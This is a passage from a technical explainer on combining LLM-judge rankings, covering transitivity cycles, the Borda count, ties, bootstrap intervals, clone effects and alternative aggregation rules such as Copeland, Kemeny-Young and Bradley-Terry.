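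Separate pairwise calls can expose this cycle, but a single ballot can't contain one, because if A comes before B in a list and B before C, then A comes before C. Separate scores can't produce a cycle either, because numbers have an order.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a measure from classical statistics to summarise how many cycles a judge produces. If every pair of n candidates has a winner and candidate i wins s_i comparisons, the number of three-way cycles is

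T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2.

The coefficient of consistency is 1 − T/T_max, where T is the number of cycles and T_max is the most possible with n candidates. It is 1 if there are no cycles and 0 if there are as many as possible. Suppose A beats B, C and D, while those three beat each other in a circle. The wins are 3, 1, 1 and 1, so T = 4 − 3 = 1. With four candidates T_max is 2, so the coefficient is 0.5, even though A is the clear winner.

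A judge can have a coefficient of 1 and still be unreliable. Pokharel and colleagues give the example of a method that shuffles the candidates at random and reports preferences that match the shuffle. It never produces a cycle, but its ranking is worthless and changes with every run. They recommend also measuring agreement between runs. When they had three models compare people in need of housing support or emergency care, Llama was the most consistent within a run and Qwen was the most stable between runs.

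### How often judges break transitivity

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They used answers from 20 models to the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark, and chose four sets of three models with different gaps in ability. For each instruction, a judge compared each set's three pairs of answers in both orders, twice per order. They averaged the probabilities the judge gave to each answer and counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

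The table gives the share of instructions on which the three verdicts were inconsistent. The GPT-4o-mini figures come from a follow-up test in the same study.

| Gap between first and second model | Gap between second and third | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 3.98% | 21.37% | 3.35% |
| Large | Small | 5.96% | 22.48% | 3.60% |
| Small | Large | 3.98% | 22.86% | 3.98% |
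| Small | Small | 8.45% | 20.87% | 3.60% |

GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when all three models were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on about a fifth of the instructions regardless of the gaps.

These rates count cycles as well as cases where A beats B but both tie with C. When Xu and colleagues removed the tie band, so that only cycles counted, every rate was below 3%. For the three similar models, GPT-4-Turbo's rate fell to 2.86% and GPT-3.5-Turbo's to 1.99%. Most of the original violations therefore came from inconsistent near-ties. For comparison, tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles.

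GPT-3.5-Turbo's low rate of strict cycles is not evidence of good judgement, though. For over 96% of instructions, it changed its preference on at least one pair when the answers swapped places. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, then decided the averaged verdicts. Such a bias would keep cycles rare, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly transitive.

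They conclude that position bias contributes to the inconsistencies but is not the only cause, because GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes inconsistent even when the order of the answers didn't change its preferences. The evidence for another cause is thin, since their counts imply that only 2 of GPT-4-Turbo's 180 violations occurred on such instructions. Position bias didn't necessarily cause the other 178, because close answers could lead to both inconsistent preferences and preferences that change with the order.

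Averaged over all instructions, the 20 models formed no strict cycles, but the margins were still inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo, this time as a contestant, tied with GPT-4o. Against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-Turbo won 72% of the time and GPT-4o won 68%, but against Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o did slightly better. When a benchmark ranks models by their win rate against one baseline, the ranking can therefore depend on which baseline it uses. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of models kept the same rank throughout. Comparing every pair of models instead modestly raised the Spearman correlation with human rankings, from 0.950 to 0.964.

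All three judges are old by now, and stronger judges tend to be more consistent. On MT-Bench, Wang and colleagues had each judge explain its choice before giving a verdict, then combined the written verdicts from the two orders. They found violations in 2.6% of triplets for GPT-4o and 23.4% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. When they averaged the probabilities from the two orders instead, the rates fell to 0.7% and 4.0%, so much of the inconsistency came from reducing each comparison to a single verdict.

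### Does it matter that a ballot hides cycles?

Hiding a cycle does little harm if the outputs are about equally good. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that cycles are common among near-equal alternatives, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons behind most measured inconsistency often matter least for recovering the right ranking. A developer who needs only one good draft can use any of three near-equal ones, and a ballot means the developer doesn't have to resolve the cycle.

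A single ranking doesn't show the evaluator when the judge can't separate the answers. This is more serious when places near a cut-off matter. If there is housing for one household and the judge's preferences among three form a cycle, the household at the top of the list is there by chance. Pokharel and colleagues regard such arbitrariness as a problem of procedural fairness, even if the system treats different groups equally on average.

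Hiding a cycle is therefore mostly a convenience when choosing an output, but it removes information that helps the evaluator decide how far to trust a ranking. The evaluator can recover some of that information by using the pairs-first prompt, which can reveal cycles within one reply, or by collecting repeated ballots. Suppose a judge ranks the same three answers three times, with the answers presented in a different order each time, and returns A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B. No ballot contains a cycle, but A beats B on two of the three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

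## Converting ranks into points with the Borda count

On a ballot with n candidates, the candidate at rank r gets a Borda score of

b = n − r,

which is the number of candidates ranked below it. With four candidates, first place is worth 3 points, second place 2, third place 1 and last place 0. The evaluator then adds up each candidate's points over all the ballots, or averages them. The three ballots A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B, which together form a cycle, give each answer 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 points, so the result is a tie.

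Theerthala (2025), in *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains*, used the Borda count to compare personal finance advice from eight language models. Theerthala had tuned one of them, which had 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), on financial questions and answers. The other seven had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. All eight answered 504 questions from Reddit. Two judge models, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, read the eight anonymous answers to each question together and ranked them for accuracy, plausibility and relevance. First place was worth 7 points and last place 0.

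### Why the steps are equal

The Borda count is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician and naval engineer who presented it to the Academy of Sciences in 1770 and published it in *On elections by ballot* in 1784. Nicholas of Cusa had proposed the same count in the 1430s for electing Holy Roman Emperors.

De Borda wanted to show that counting only first choices can elect the candidate most voters like least. In an example with 21 voters, A gets 8 first places, B gets 7 and C gets 6, but 13 voters put A last. With 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third, C gets 47 points, B 42 and A 37, the reverse of their order by first places. The modern version gives 2, 1 and 0 points instead, which lowers each candidate's total by 21 and leaves the gaps between candidates unchanged.

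If a voter ranks A first, B second and C third, B's merit could lie anywhere between A's and C's, and the ballot gives no reason to place it closer to either. De Borda therefore concluded that the step from A to B should count as much as the step from B to C. This equal spacing is reasonable when the evaluator has only the ballot, but it is harder to defend when the judge has also scored the answers 9, 8 and 1.

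### Mean rank and share of rivals beaten

Averaging b = n − r over any number of ballots gives

mean Borda score = n − mean rank.

With eight models, a mean rank of 2.5 gives a mean Borda score of 5.5. Sorting by Borda score always gives the same order as sorting by mean rank.

Dividing the Borda score by n − 1 gives the normalised Borda score, which runs from 0 to 1. *On the Distortion of Voting with Multiple Representative Candidates* (2017) writes it as 1 − k/(n − 1), where k is the number of candidates ranked above the one in question. It also equals an average win rate. Let w_ij be the share of ballots that rank candidate i above candidate j. On each ballot, the Borda score of i counts the rivals below it, so its average over all ballots is the sum of w_ij over all rivals j. Dividing by n − 1 gives

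normalised Borda score of i = (1/(n − 1)) Σ w_ij.

A mean of 5.5 points out of 7 gives a normalised score of 0.79, which means the model ranks above a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen ballot 79% of the time.

De Borda proved that, with three candidates, a first place is worth two wins in pairwise elections, a second place one and a third place none. He preferred ranked ballots to separate pairwise elections because the number of elections grows too quickly with the number of candidates. Saari (2022), in *Selecting a voting method*, bases much of the case for the Borda count on this link between rankings and pairwise votes, since it makes the count a natural extension of the majority vote between two candidates. The link also lets an evaluator who already has a verdict on every pair calculate Borda scores without collecting ballots.

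The points on each ballot total n(n − 1)/2. With eight models that is 28, so the average is always 3.5 per model. The gap between a model's mean and the maximum of 7 measures only how often rivals finish ahead, although Theerthala suggests reading it as room for improvement.

Raw and normalised scores give the same order when every ballot has the same number of candidates. The finance evaluation's protocol uses raw points but its breakdown by topic refers to normalised ones, which is slightly confusing. Because every ballot has eight models, the two differ only by a factor of 7.

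### Ties

If a ballot allows ties, the usual rule gives a candidate one point for each rival below it and half a point for each rival tied with it. When a judge puts A and C in the top tier, B in the next and D in the last, A and C get 2.5 points each, B gets 1 and D gets 0.

*Borda Aggregation Dynamics of Preference Orderings on Networks* (2026) states an equivalent rule, giving tied candidates the average of the scores for the places they occupy. If g candidates tie and k candidates rank below them, their places are worth k through k + g − 1 points, which average k + (g − 1)/2.

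*Modeling Single-Peakedness for Votes with Ties* (2016) defines several alternatives and illustrates them on a ballot where A and B tie for first, C and D tie behind them, and E is last:

| Rule | A and B | C and D | E | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the tied places | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 10 |
| Lowest of the tied places | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Highest of the tied places | 4 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
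| Number of tiers below | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Only the average keeps the total at 10, the same as on a ballot without ties. It also preserves the link to win rates, if a tie counts as half a win. The choice matters most when an evaluator turns pointwise scores into ranks, because those scores often tie.

### When Borda totals and mean scores disagree

Suppose a judge scores four systems on three prompts, and the evaluator also converts the scores for each prompt into Borda points:

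| System | Scores | Mean score | Borda points | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 8, 3 | 6.33 | 3, 3, 2 | 8 |
| B | 7, 7, 9 | 7.67 | 2, 2, 3 | 7 |
| C | 5, 5, 2 | 4.00 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| D | 3, 4, 1 | 2.67 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

A wins on Borda points, but B has the higher mean score. A scores 1 point higher than B on each of the first two prompts and 6 points lower on the third. These margins sum to 1 + 1 − 6 = −4, so A's mean over the three prompts is about 1.33 points lower. But A and B are ranked next to each other on every prompt, so each margin is worth one Borda point regardless of its size, and A finishes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 point ahead.

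If B had scored 4 on the third prompt instead of 9, the ballots would be the same, but B's mean would drop to 6.00 and A would be ahead by both methods. Someone who has only the ballots can't tell which case occurred.

System A gives the better answer more often, but B is the safer choice when avoiding bad answers matters more. With a pass mark of 5, B passes on every prompt, while A fails on the third.

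It also depends on whether the 9 is right. If the judge had overrated a fluent but mistaken answer that deserved a 4, the mean would have picked the wrong system and the Borda count the right one. A mean gives the most influence to prompts on which the judge's scores are widely spread, whereas every ballot contributes the same number of Borda points. Borda points therefore protect against a few wild scores, but they also discard large differences that are real.

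### Other weights for each place

The Borda count is one of many scoring rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* defines as methods that assign a fixed number of points to each place, with no place worth more than the one above it. Three alternatives give more weight to the top, shown here for four candidates next to the normalised Borda score:

| Rule | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
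|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised Borda | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| First place only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/r | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Exponential decay, halving | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

*Vote'n'Rank* (2022) applies the first three rules to language models by treating each benchmark task as a ballot. Under exponential decay, each place is worth a fixed fraction of the place above it, and the evaluator can choose the fraction.

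None of these rules would put B above A in the example. A has two first places and one second place, while B has one first place and two second places. A's total minus B's is therefore the value of a first place minus the value of a second place, which is never negative.

On other ballots, the winner depends on the weights. In an example from Saari, 15 people choose a drink. Six rank milk first, then wine, then beer. Five rank beer first, then wine, then milk. Four rank wine first, then beer, then milk.

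| Rule | Milk | Beer | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place only | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 1/r | 9 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Exponential decay, halving | 8.25 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| Borda (2, 1, 0) | 12 | 14 | 19 |

Milk wins if only first places count, although nine of the 15 people put it last. The Borda count reverses the order. Saari gets seven different rankings, some with ties, from the same ballots by varying the weights.

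#### Which weights are best?

If the goal is to pick the candidate with the highest average quality, the best weight for a place is the average quality of the candidates that finish there. Armstrong and Mattei (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Optimal Voting*, covering several ways of averaging the voters' benefits. Their proof assumes that voters' valuations are independent and come from the same distribution, which favours no candidate in advance.

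The Borda count is best when quality is uniformly distributed. With four candidates whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected values from first place to last are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which are equally spaced, as Borda points are. If quality instead follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that most answers are mediocre and a few are excellent, the expected values are 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25. The step from second place to first is then twice the step from third to second, so weights that favour the top are better.

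The assumptions fit judge models imperfectly. If one system is better than another, its valuations do not come from the same distribution as the other's, and ballots for the same prompt are not independent. The result is still useful for thinking about weights. An evaluator who has pointwise scores for some of the prompts could average the scores at each rank. In the example with systems A to D, those averages are 8.33, 5.67, 4.00 and 2.67, so the gap between first and second place is twice the gap between third and fourth.

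Tests on real rankings also suggest that equal steps are not always best. In the 2016 study *Optimizing positional scoring rules for rank aggregation*, 1/r weights did better than Borda on its real-world rankings, which had six places. Borda is a sensible default without information about the gaps, but an evaluator should check whether the winner changes under 1/r weights.

### From ballots to a single number

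Theerthala had DeepSeek-V3 rank the answers to each question five times and Kimi-K2 three times, with the answers in a new random order each time. For each question and criterion, Theerthala averaged a model's points over each judge's runs, then averaged the two judges. Theerthala then averaged these results over the questions to get a score for each criterion. The overall score is the plain average of the three criterion scores.

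The order of averaging matters because the judges ran different numbers of times. Suppose a model averages 5 points over five runs of DeepSeek-V3 and 4 points over three runs of Kimi-K2. Averaging within each judge first gives (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5. Pooling all eight ballots gives (5 × 5 + 3 × 4)/8 = 4.625, because DeepSeek-V3 gets five eighths of the weight. Averaging within judges first is better because extra runs reduce a judge's noise but not its bias.

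However, the number of runs is not entirely clear. The main text describes five and three repeated runs, while the appendix calls the judges "5-shot" and "3-shot". "Shots" normally means worked examples in the prompt, and the appendix says the prompts contained examples, so both descriptions could be true. The difference affects how far the averages can be trusted, because repeated runs on shuffled lists average out random noise and position bias, while extra examples in one prompt don't.

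Theerthala excluded judges from the Qwen and Gemini families because the tuned model was based on Qwen and trained on data that Gemini had helped to create. This was meant to prevent judges from favouring related models, but a possible conflict remained because DeepSeek made both one of the judges and one of the eight models being compared, a 14-billion-parameter model.

QwQ-32B, the largest model, ranked first on all three criteria. The tuned 8-billion-parameter model ranked fourth on relevance, near the top on plausibility and in the middle on accuracy.

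#### Agreement between the judges

Theerthala compared the two judges' rankings question by question. Overall, Kendall's τ was 0.64 and Spearman's ρ was 0.79. Agreement was highest for relevance (τ = 0.69, ρ = 0.83) and lower for accuracy and plausibility (τ = 0.62 and ρ ≈ 0.77 for each).

Eight models make 28 pairs. Without ties, a τ of 0.64 means that the judges ordered about 82% of the pairs the same way and reversed about five on a typical question. Theerthala takes the higher value of ρ as a sign that most disagreements were swaps between models ranked close together. That is plausible, but ρ is often higher than τ for the same rankings, so the difference is weaker evidence than it looks.

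Five reversed pairs can produce different values of ρ, depending on how they arise. If one model falls from first place to sixth and nothing else changes, ρ is 0.64. If two pairs of neighbours swap places and three other consecutive models reverse their order, ρ is 0.86. The reported 0.79 is closer to the second figure, but it is an average over 504 questions and could combine many small disagreements with some large ones.

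Judge models tend to agree more closely once results are averaged over many questions. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), which tests models on legal tasks for court judges, the overall rankings from four judge models agreed with an average τ of 0.91. That isn't directly comparable with the 0.64 for single questions, and neither figure measures whether the judge models were right.

#### The reasons and limits Theerthala gives

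Theerthala gives three reasons for choosing the Borda count. It uses the whole ranking, not just first place. With a fixed set of models, the evaluator can average points without normalising them. It is also not very sensitive to small errors, since swapping two adjacent models changes each one's score by only 1 point. In this evaluation, one swap on a single DeepSeek-V3 ballot would change each model's score for that question by 0.1 and its average over all 504 questions by about 0.0002.

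This robustness applies only to random errors. If a judge always ranks one model a place too high, the average points it gives that model will be a full point too high.

Theerthala also lists limits of the Borda count. It assumes equal gaps between places, although a judge may see a bigger gap near the top. Adding or removing a model can change the other models' scores and even their order. Judges who know the rule could also rank a strong rival last to help their favourite, though this is mainly a concern with human judges.

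### Resampling whole prompts

A Borda average needs an interval to show how much it depends on the particular prompts in the test. The bootstrap, a standard way to calculate one, repeatedly draws a new set of prompts from the original set and recalculates the result. For ballots, the steps are as follows:

1. From the m prompts in the test, draw m at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
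2. For each prompt drawn, keep every ballot from every judge and every run.
3. Recalculate the average Borda score of every candidate from these ballots, and the difference between any two candidates of interest.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The evaluator should resample whole prompts because the ranks on a ballot depend on each other. If A moves up a place, another candidate has to move down. Resampling each candidate's points separately would remove this dependence.

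In the example with A to D, A's lead over B in Borda points is +1, +1 and −1 on the three prompts, or 0.33 on average. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three prompts with replacement, few enough to check them all. A is ahead in 20 of them (74%), and the 95% interval for its average lead runs from −1 to +1. Three prompts are too few to say which system would get more Borda points on new prompts. The mean scores are also inconclusive, with B ahead in 19 of the 27 draws.

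Resampling A's points and B's points separately would give a standard error of 0.38 for the lead, instead of the correct 0.54. The interval would be too narrow because A loses a point exactly when B gains one, and separate resampling removes that correlation.

Repeated ballots for the same prompt cause a similar problem. If the finance judges ran five and three times on each question, they returned 4,032 ballots per criterion for only 504 questions. If the eight ballots for each question were identical, treating them as independent would make the interval about 2.8 times too narrow (the square root of 8). *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations, cites earlier work in which standard errors that account for repeated sampling can be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

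The correction is sometimes much smaller. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared research proposals written by four models, with six pairwise comparisons for each of 200 sets of background papers. Resampling whole sets made the intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling single comparisons, but the order of the four models was the same in all 10,000 draws.

*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) also scored every model on the same resampled prompts, and the full ranking was not stable. But keeping an exact rank is a strict test, because a model that slips one place may still be well ahead of most others. Reporting an interval for each difference that matters is usually more informative.

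An evaluator who only wants to know whether A beats B should not use the difference in Borda points, because it also counts the candidates that finish between them. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) shows that a common significance test has the same flaw, so the difference between two algorithms can be significant or not depending on which others are in the experiment. It recommends tests that use only the results of the two algorithms being compared. The simplest is the sign test, which counts how often each one wins. If a prompt has several ballots, the evaluator should first combine them into one result for that prompt.

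### Borda points per billion parameters

Theerthala also divides each model's average Borda score by its number of parameters in billions, to measure quality relative to size. The tuned 8-billion-parameter model then ranks first on all three criteria, ahead of QwQ-32B, which has the highest scores before the division.

Zero Borda points doesn't mean zero quality. If the evaluator adds a ninth model that always comes last, every other model gains 1 point per ballot even though its answers haven't changed. The ratio of points to billions of parameters then rises by 1/8, or 0.125, for an 8-billion-parameter model, but by only 1/32, or 0.031, for a 32-billion-parameter model.

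This can reverse the result. Suppose the small model averages 1 point and the large one 6:

| | Small model (8 billion) | Large model (32 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models | 1/8 = 0.125 | 6/32 = 0.188 |
| With a ninth that is always last | 2/8 = 0.250 | 7/32 = 0.219 |

De Borda's original points would have the same effect, because they give last place 1 point instead of 0. That change makes no difference to an ordinary Borda ranking. Normalising the scores doesn't solve the problem either, because it divides every model's points by the same number.

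The measure also favours small models heavily. With eight contestants, a 32-billion-parameter model that comes first on every ballot has an efficiency score of 7/32, or 0.219. An 8-billion-parameter model gets the same score with an average of 1.75 points, which is a mean rank of 6.25 out of 8.

Theerthala says that the ratio is no substitute for the absolute scores and does not account for running costs. In the evaluation, answering all 504 questions cost $0.96 with the tuned model and $22.33 with QwQ-32B. Showing each model's cost next to its mean rank would let readers weigh price against quality without relying on an arbitrary zero.

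## How Borda totals can mislead, and other ways to combine rankings

A candidate's Borda total depends on which other candidates are on the ballot, so adding one can change the order of two others. In the example with systems A to D, A led B by 8 points to 7. Suppose the evaluator adds system E, which the judge ranks third on the first two prompts and between B and A on the third, and then adds F, a near-copy of E that the judge always ranks directly below it.

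| Systems | Prompts 1 and 2 | Prompt 3 | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to D | A, B, C, D | B, A, C, D | 8 | 7 |
| With E | A, B, E, C, D | B, E, A, C, D | 10 | 10 |
| With E and F | A, B, E, F, C, D | B, E, F, A, C, D | 12 | 13 |

A and B kept the same order on every ballot, yet the lead passed from A to B. The gap between two candidates on a ballot is one point, plus one for every candidate between them. A ranks directly above B on the first two prompts, so A gains one point over B on each. On the third, B's lead grows from one point to two and then three as first one and then two candidates are ranked between them.

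### Independence, clones and the Condorcet winner

The example shows that the Borda count lacks three properties. The first is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the final order of two candidates to depend only on how each ballot orders those two.

The second is resistance to clones. Clones are candidates that appear next to each other on every ballot. E and F are clones, so F's position gives the evaluator almost no information beyond E's, but adding F still decides the winner.

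The third concerns the Condorcet winner, a candidate that beats each of the others on a majority of ballots. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, a contemporary and critic of de Borda. With all six systems, A beats B, E and F on two of the three ballots and C and D on all three. A is therefore the Condorcet winner, but the Borda count elects B.

The Borda count may not rank a Condorcet winner first, but it always gives that candidate an above-average total, because it beats each rival on more than half the ballots. Here A has 12 points and the average is 7.5. Likewise, a candidate that loses to every rival on a majority of ballots always gets a below-average total, so it finishes below the Condorcet winner. Saari notes that no other rule with fixed points for each place guarantees this order.

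### When a developer could exploit this

E comes directly below B on every ballot. B's developer could therefore produce the same result by entering two slightly weaker versions of B. Each version adds a point to B's lead over A on ballots where B beats A, but doesn't change the gap where A beats B, because it ranks below both.

A developer can reverse a Borda result by entering a weaker version of its own model. Suppose models A and B are always adjacent in the ranking and A beats B on 60 prompts out of 100, so A leads by 20 points. If B's developer enters a version that always ranks just below B, that version separates B from A whenever B wins. B's 40 wins are then worth two points each, while A's 60 wins are still worth one, so B leads by 20.

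The extra entries have to be reliably worse than B. If the judge can't tell a copy from B and orders the two at random, B gains an average of half a point on A where it beats A and loses half a point to A where A beats B. In the same example, A's lead would grow from 20 points to 30.

The trick is possible when a leaderboard accepts several entries from one developer and ranks them by Borda points or, equivalently, by average win rate against all entrants. It can also happen by accident, as when a team compares five versions of its own model with one competitor. An evaluator can largely prevent it by fixing the list of systems in advance and allowing one entry per developer.

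Deleting E and F from the existing ballots and recounting requires no more calls to the judge, but it doesn't undo any effect E and F had on how the judge ordered A and B.

### Saari's defence and the Condorcet reply

Saari argues that majority votes on separate pairs discard information about the other candidates. In one example, 30 voters rank six candidates: Ann, Barb, Connie, Deanna, Elaine and Fred. Ten voters rank them alphabetically. Another ten use the same order but move Ann to the bottom, and the last ten move Ann to fifth place and Barb to sixth.

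Suppose the voters compare two candidates at a time and keep the winner. Deanna beats Elaine, Connie beats Deanna, Barb beats Connie, Ann beats Barb and Fred beats Ann. Fred wins, although every voter prefers each of Connie, Deanna and Elaine to Fred. The Borda count uses all 15 pairs and puts Connie first with 120 points and Fred last with 30. This is a good reason not to use a pairwise knockout to pick the best of several drafts if the judge's preferences contain cycles.

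Saari uses the same idea to reinterpret Arrow's theorem, which is often summarised as proof that no voting method for three or more candidates is fair. One of the theorem's conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives, allows only rules that treat each pair of candidates separately. Saari therefore concludes that the theorem shows a problem with comparing pairs separately, and that violating independence is not a flaw in the Borda count.

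The other main argument is that some ballots should cancel out. If one ballot ranks A > B > C and another ranks C > B > A, removing both should not change the result. Saari makes the same claim about the three ballots A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, because each candidate occupies each place once. In both cases, the Borda count gives every candidate the same number of points, so removing the ballots never changes its winner.

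Adding a cycle of ballots can change which output wins the majority comparisons, even though it gives every output the same number of Borda points. Take two ballots that rank B, A, C and one that ranks A, B, C. B beats A by 2 to 1. Now add two copies of the cycle (A, B, C; B, C, A; C, A, B), which makes nine ballots. A now beats both B and C by 5 to 4, so A becomes the Condorcet winner. B still wins the Borda count, with 11 points to A's 10.

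Risse (2005), in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, defends the majority side. The rule Risse defends is the Kemeny-Young rule, which picks the ranking with the most support over all pairs. It always gives at least one ranking, even when plain majority votes produce a cycle and therefore no ranking. Reversed ballots cancel under the Kemeny-Young rule too.

The dispute is therefore about the cyclic ballots. Risse points out that they are neutral between candidates but not between pairwise opinions. Two of the three put A above B, so deleting all three removes net evidence for A over B. Whether they should cancel out depends on whether the goal is to measure support for each candidate or for each ranking. Risse concludes that both rules are reasonable and that neither side has an argument that should persuade the other.

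Saari also objects that pairwise totals can't distinguish the three cyclic ballots from a set that includes a voter with circular preferences. Risse replies that this doesn't matter when the evaluator has the ballots, since each one is a proper ranking. But separate pairwise calls to a judge model can produce circular preferences. Saari (2006), in *Which is better*, notes that the Borda count still works on such data because it only adds up wins, and that it treats the cycle as a tie.

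Risse also quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who defended Borda against the objection that adding options can change the result. Dummett saw the count as "a rough means of weighting preferences", in which the number of options a voter ranks between two candidates indicates how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. On this view, adding options makes the measure finer, so the result should be able to change.

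That defence fits E better than F. The judge scored A and B one point apart on the first two prompts and six points apart on the third, and E fell in the six-point gap. E's position gives some information about the margin that the first ballots lacked, and it moves the Borda result towards the mean scores, which favoured B. F is nearly the same system as E, so including it mostly counts the same evidence twice.

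### From voters to noisy judgements

Some of this debate is about what a society owes its voters. For instance, Risse discusses the argument that majority rule lets the most people exercise self-determination. That argument doesn't apply when the ballots are repeated calls to a judge model.

The argument from accuracy does carry over. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if judgements between two options are independent and each is more likely right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. Risse cites the economist Peyton Young, who extended this to rankings. The Kemeny-Young ranking is the one most likely to be the true order, but if the judge is only slightly better than chance, the Borda winner is the candidate most likely to be best.

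To see why, suppose there is one true order, every order is equally likely in advance, and the judge gets each pair right with probability p, independently. If an order agrees with s of the pairwise verdicts on the ballots, its likelihood is proportional to

x^s, where x = p/(1 − p).

The most likely order, the Kemeny-Young ranking, has the largest s. The chance that a candidate is best comes from adding x^s over every order that puts it first. When p is close to one half, x^s is approximately 1 + s ln x. Verdicts between the other candidates then add the same amount to every candidate's sum, so the sums differ only in each candidate's own wins, which are its Borda total.

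In the nine-ballot example, the chance that A is best is proportional to x¹⁷ + x¹², and the chance that B is best to x¹⁶ + x¹⁵. With these same ballots, B is more likely to be best if the judge gets fewer than about 59% of pairs right, and A is if it gets more right.

Judge models don't meet these assumptions exactly. A judge is usually more accurate on easy pairs than on close ones, and its errors are not independent because a bias, for example a preference for long answers, affects every ballot.

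When ballots come from different prompts, there may be no single true order. A may be better on the first two prompts and B on the third. In that case no ballot is mistaken, and the evaluator has to decide what "better overall" means. Majority comparisons favour the system that beats each rival more often than it loses to it, the Borda count favours the one that beats the most rivals on average, and neither measures average quality. The jury argument is therefore more convincing for repeated ballots on one prompt than for totals over many prompts.

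### Four other ways to combine ballots

All the rules except one need only the number of ballots on which each candidate beats each other candidate. For the six systems, these are:

| | over A | over B | over E | over F | over C | over D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| B | 1 | – | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| E | 1 | 0 | – | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 3 | 3 | 7 |
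| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The totals are the Borda scores.

**Copeland.** A candidate's Copeland score is the number of rivals it beats on a majority of ballots, minus the number that beat it. A beats all five rivals and scores +5. B beats four, loses to A and scores +3. The size of each majority doesn't matter, so A's 2–1 win over B counts as much as B's 3–0 win over E.

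A Condorcet winner always has the highest Copeland score. When there isn't one, adding a clone can still change the ranking. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three have a score of 0. Suppose we add a clone of C that loses to C but otherwise has the same results. B and C now have two wins and one loss each, while A has one win and two losses.

The **Kemeny-Young** rule picks the order that disagrees least with the ballots. For each possible order, the evaluator counts the pairs that each ballot ranks the other way round, then adds up the counts. The order A, B, E, F, C, D matches the first two ballots and disagrees with the third on three pairs (A against B, E and F), so its total is 3. Moving B ahead of A raises the total to 4. No order has a total below 3, so A wins.

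Unlike Copeland, Kemeny-Young uses the size of each majority, but it doesn't use how many places separate two candidates on a ballot. A program can check all 720 orders of six candidates, but ten candidates have more than 3.6 million, and no known fast method works for every large set.

**Bradley-Terry.** This is a statistical model that gives each candidate a strength s. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, give the formula as

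P(i beats j) = σ(s_i − s_j),

where σ is the logistic function. Software chooses the strengths that make the observed results most likely. At the solution, each candidate's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair has the same number of comparisons, a candidate with more wins must have a higher strength, so the order is the same as Borda's. Switching from Borda to Bradley-Terry therefore does nothing about clones when the ballots are complete.

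The model puts B first in the example. It fits one strength per candidate to all the results, so it predicts that B would beat A about 61% of the time, even though B did so on only one ballot out of three. C and D never beat any of the other four, so their strengths have no finite best value. Software usually needs a penalty to keep such estimates finite.

Bradley-Terry is more useful when some pairs have few comparisons or none, since it accounts for the strength of each candidate's opponents. It can also use the judge's probabilities in place of wins and losses. Qian and colleagues extend it to several judges by dividing each difference in strength by a number fitted to each judge, larger for noisier ones. On benchmarks of generated text, this did better than averaging the judges equally and needed no human labels. But the method estimates each judge's reliability from the comparisons alone,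 so a judge with a consistent bias could still get a lot of weight.

**Plackett-Luce.** This model treats a ballot as a series of choices. The judge picks first place from all the candidates, second place from the rest, and so on. If each candidate has a positive weight v, the probability of picking candidate i next is

v_i / (sum of v over the candidates not yet placed).

With weights of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, the probability of the ballot A, B, C is 4/7 × 2/3, or 0.38. Fitting the model requires the full ballots, because the probability of each choice depends on which candidates are left. In the six-system example, the fitted weights, which sum to 1, are 0.54 for B, 0.23 for A, 0.18 for E and 0.05 for F, while those for C and D approach 0. A's weight is low because the third ballot ranks it below even the weak F.

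| Rule | Winner | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | B | how many rivals each candidate beats | which rivals they are |
| Copeland | A | who wins each pair | the size of the majority |
| Kemeny-Young | A | the size of each pairwise majority | the number of places between candidates |
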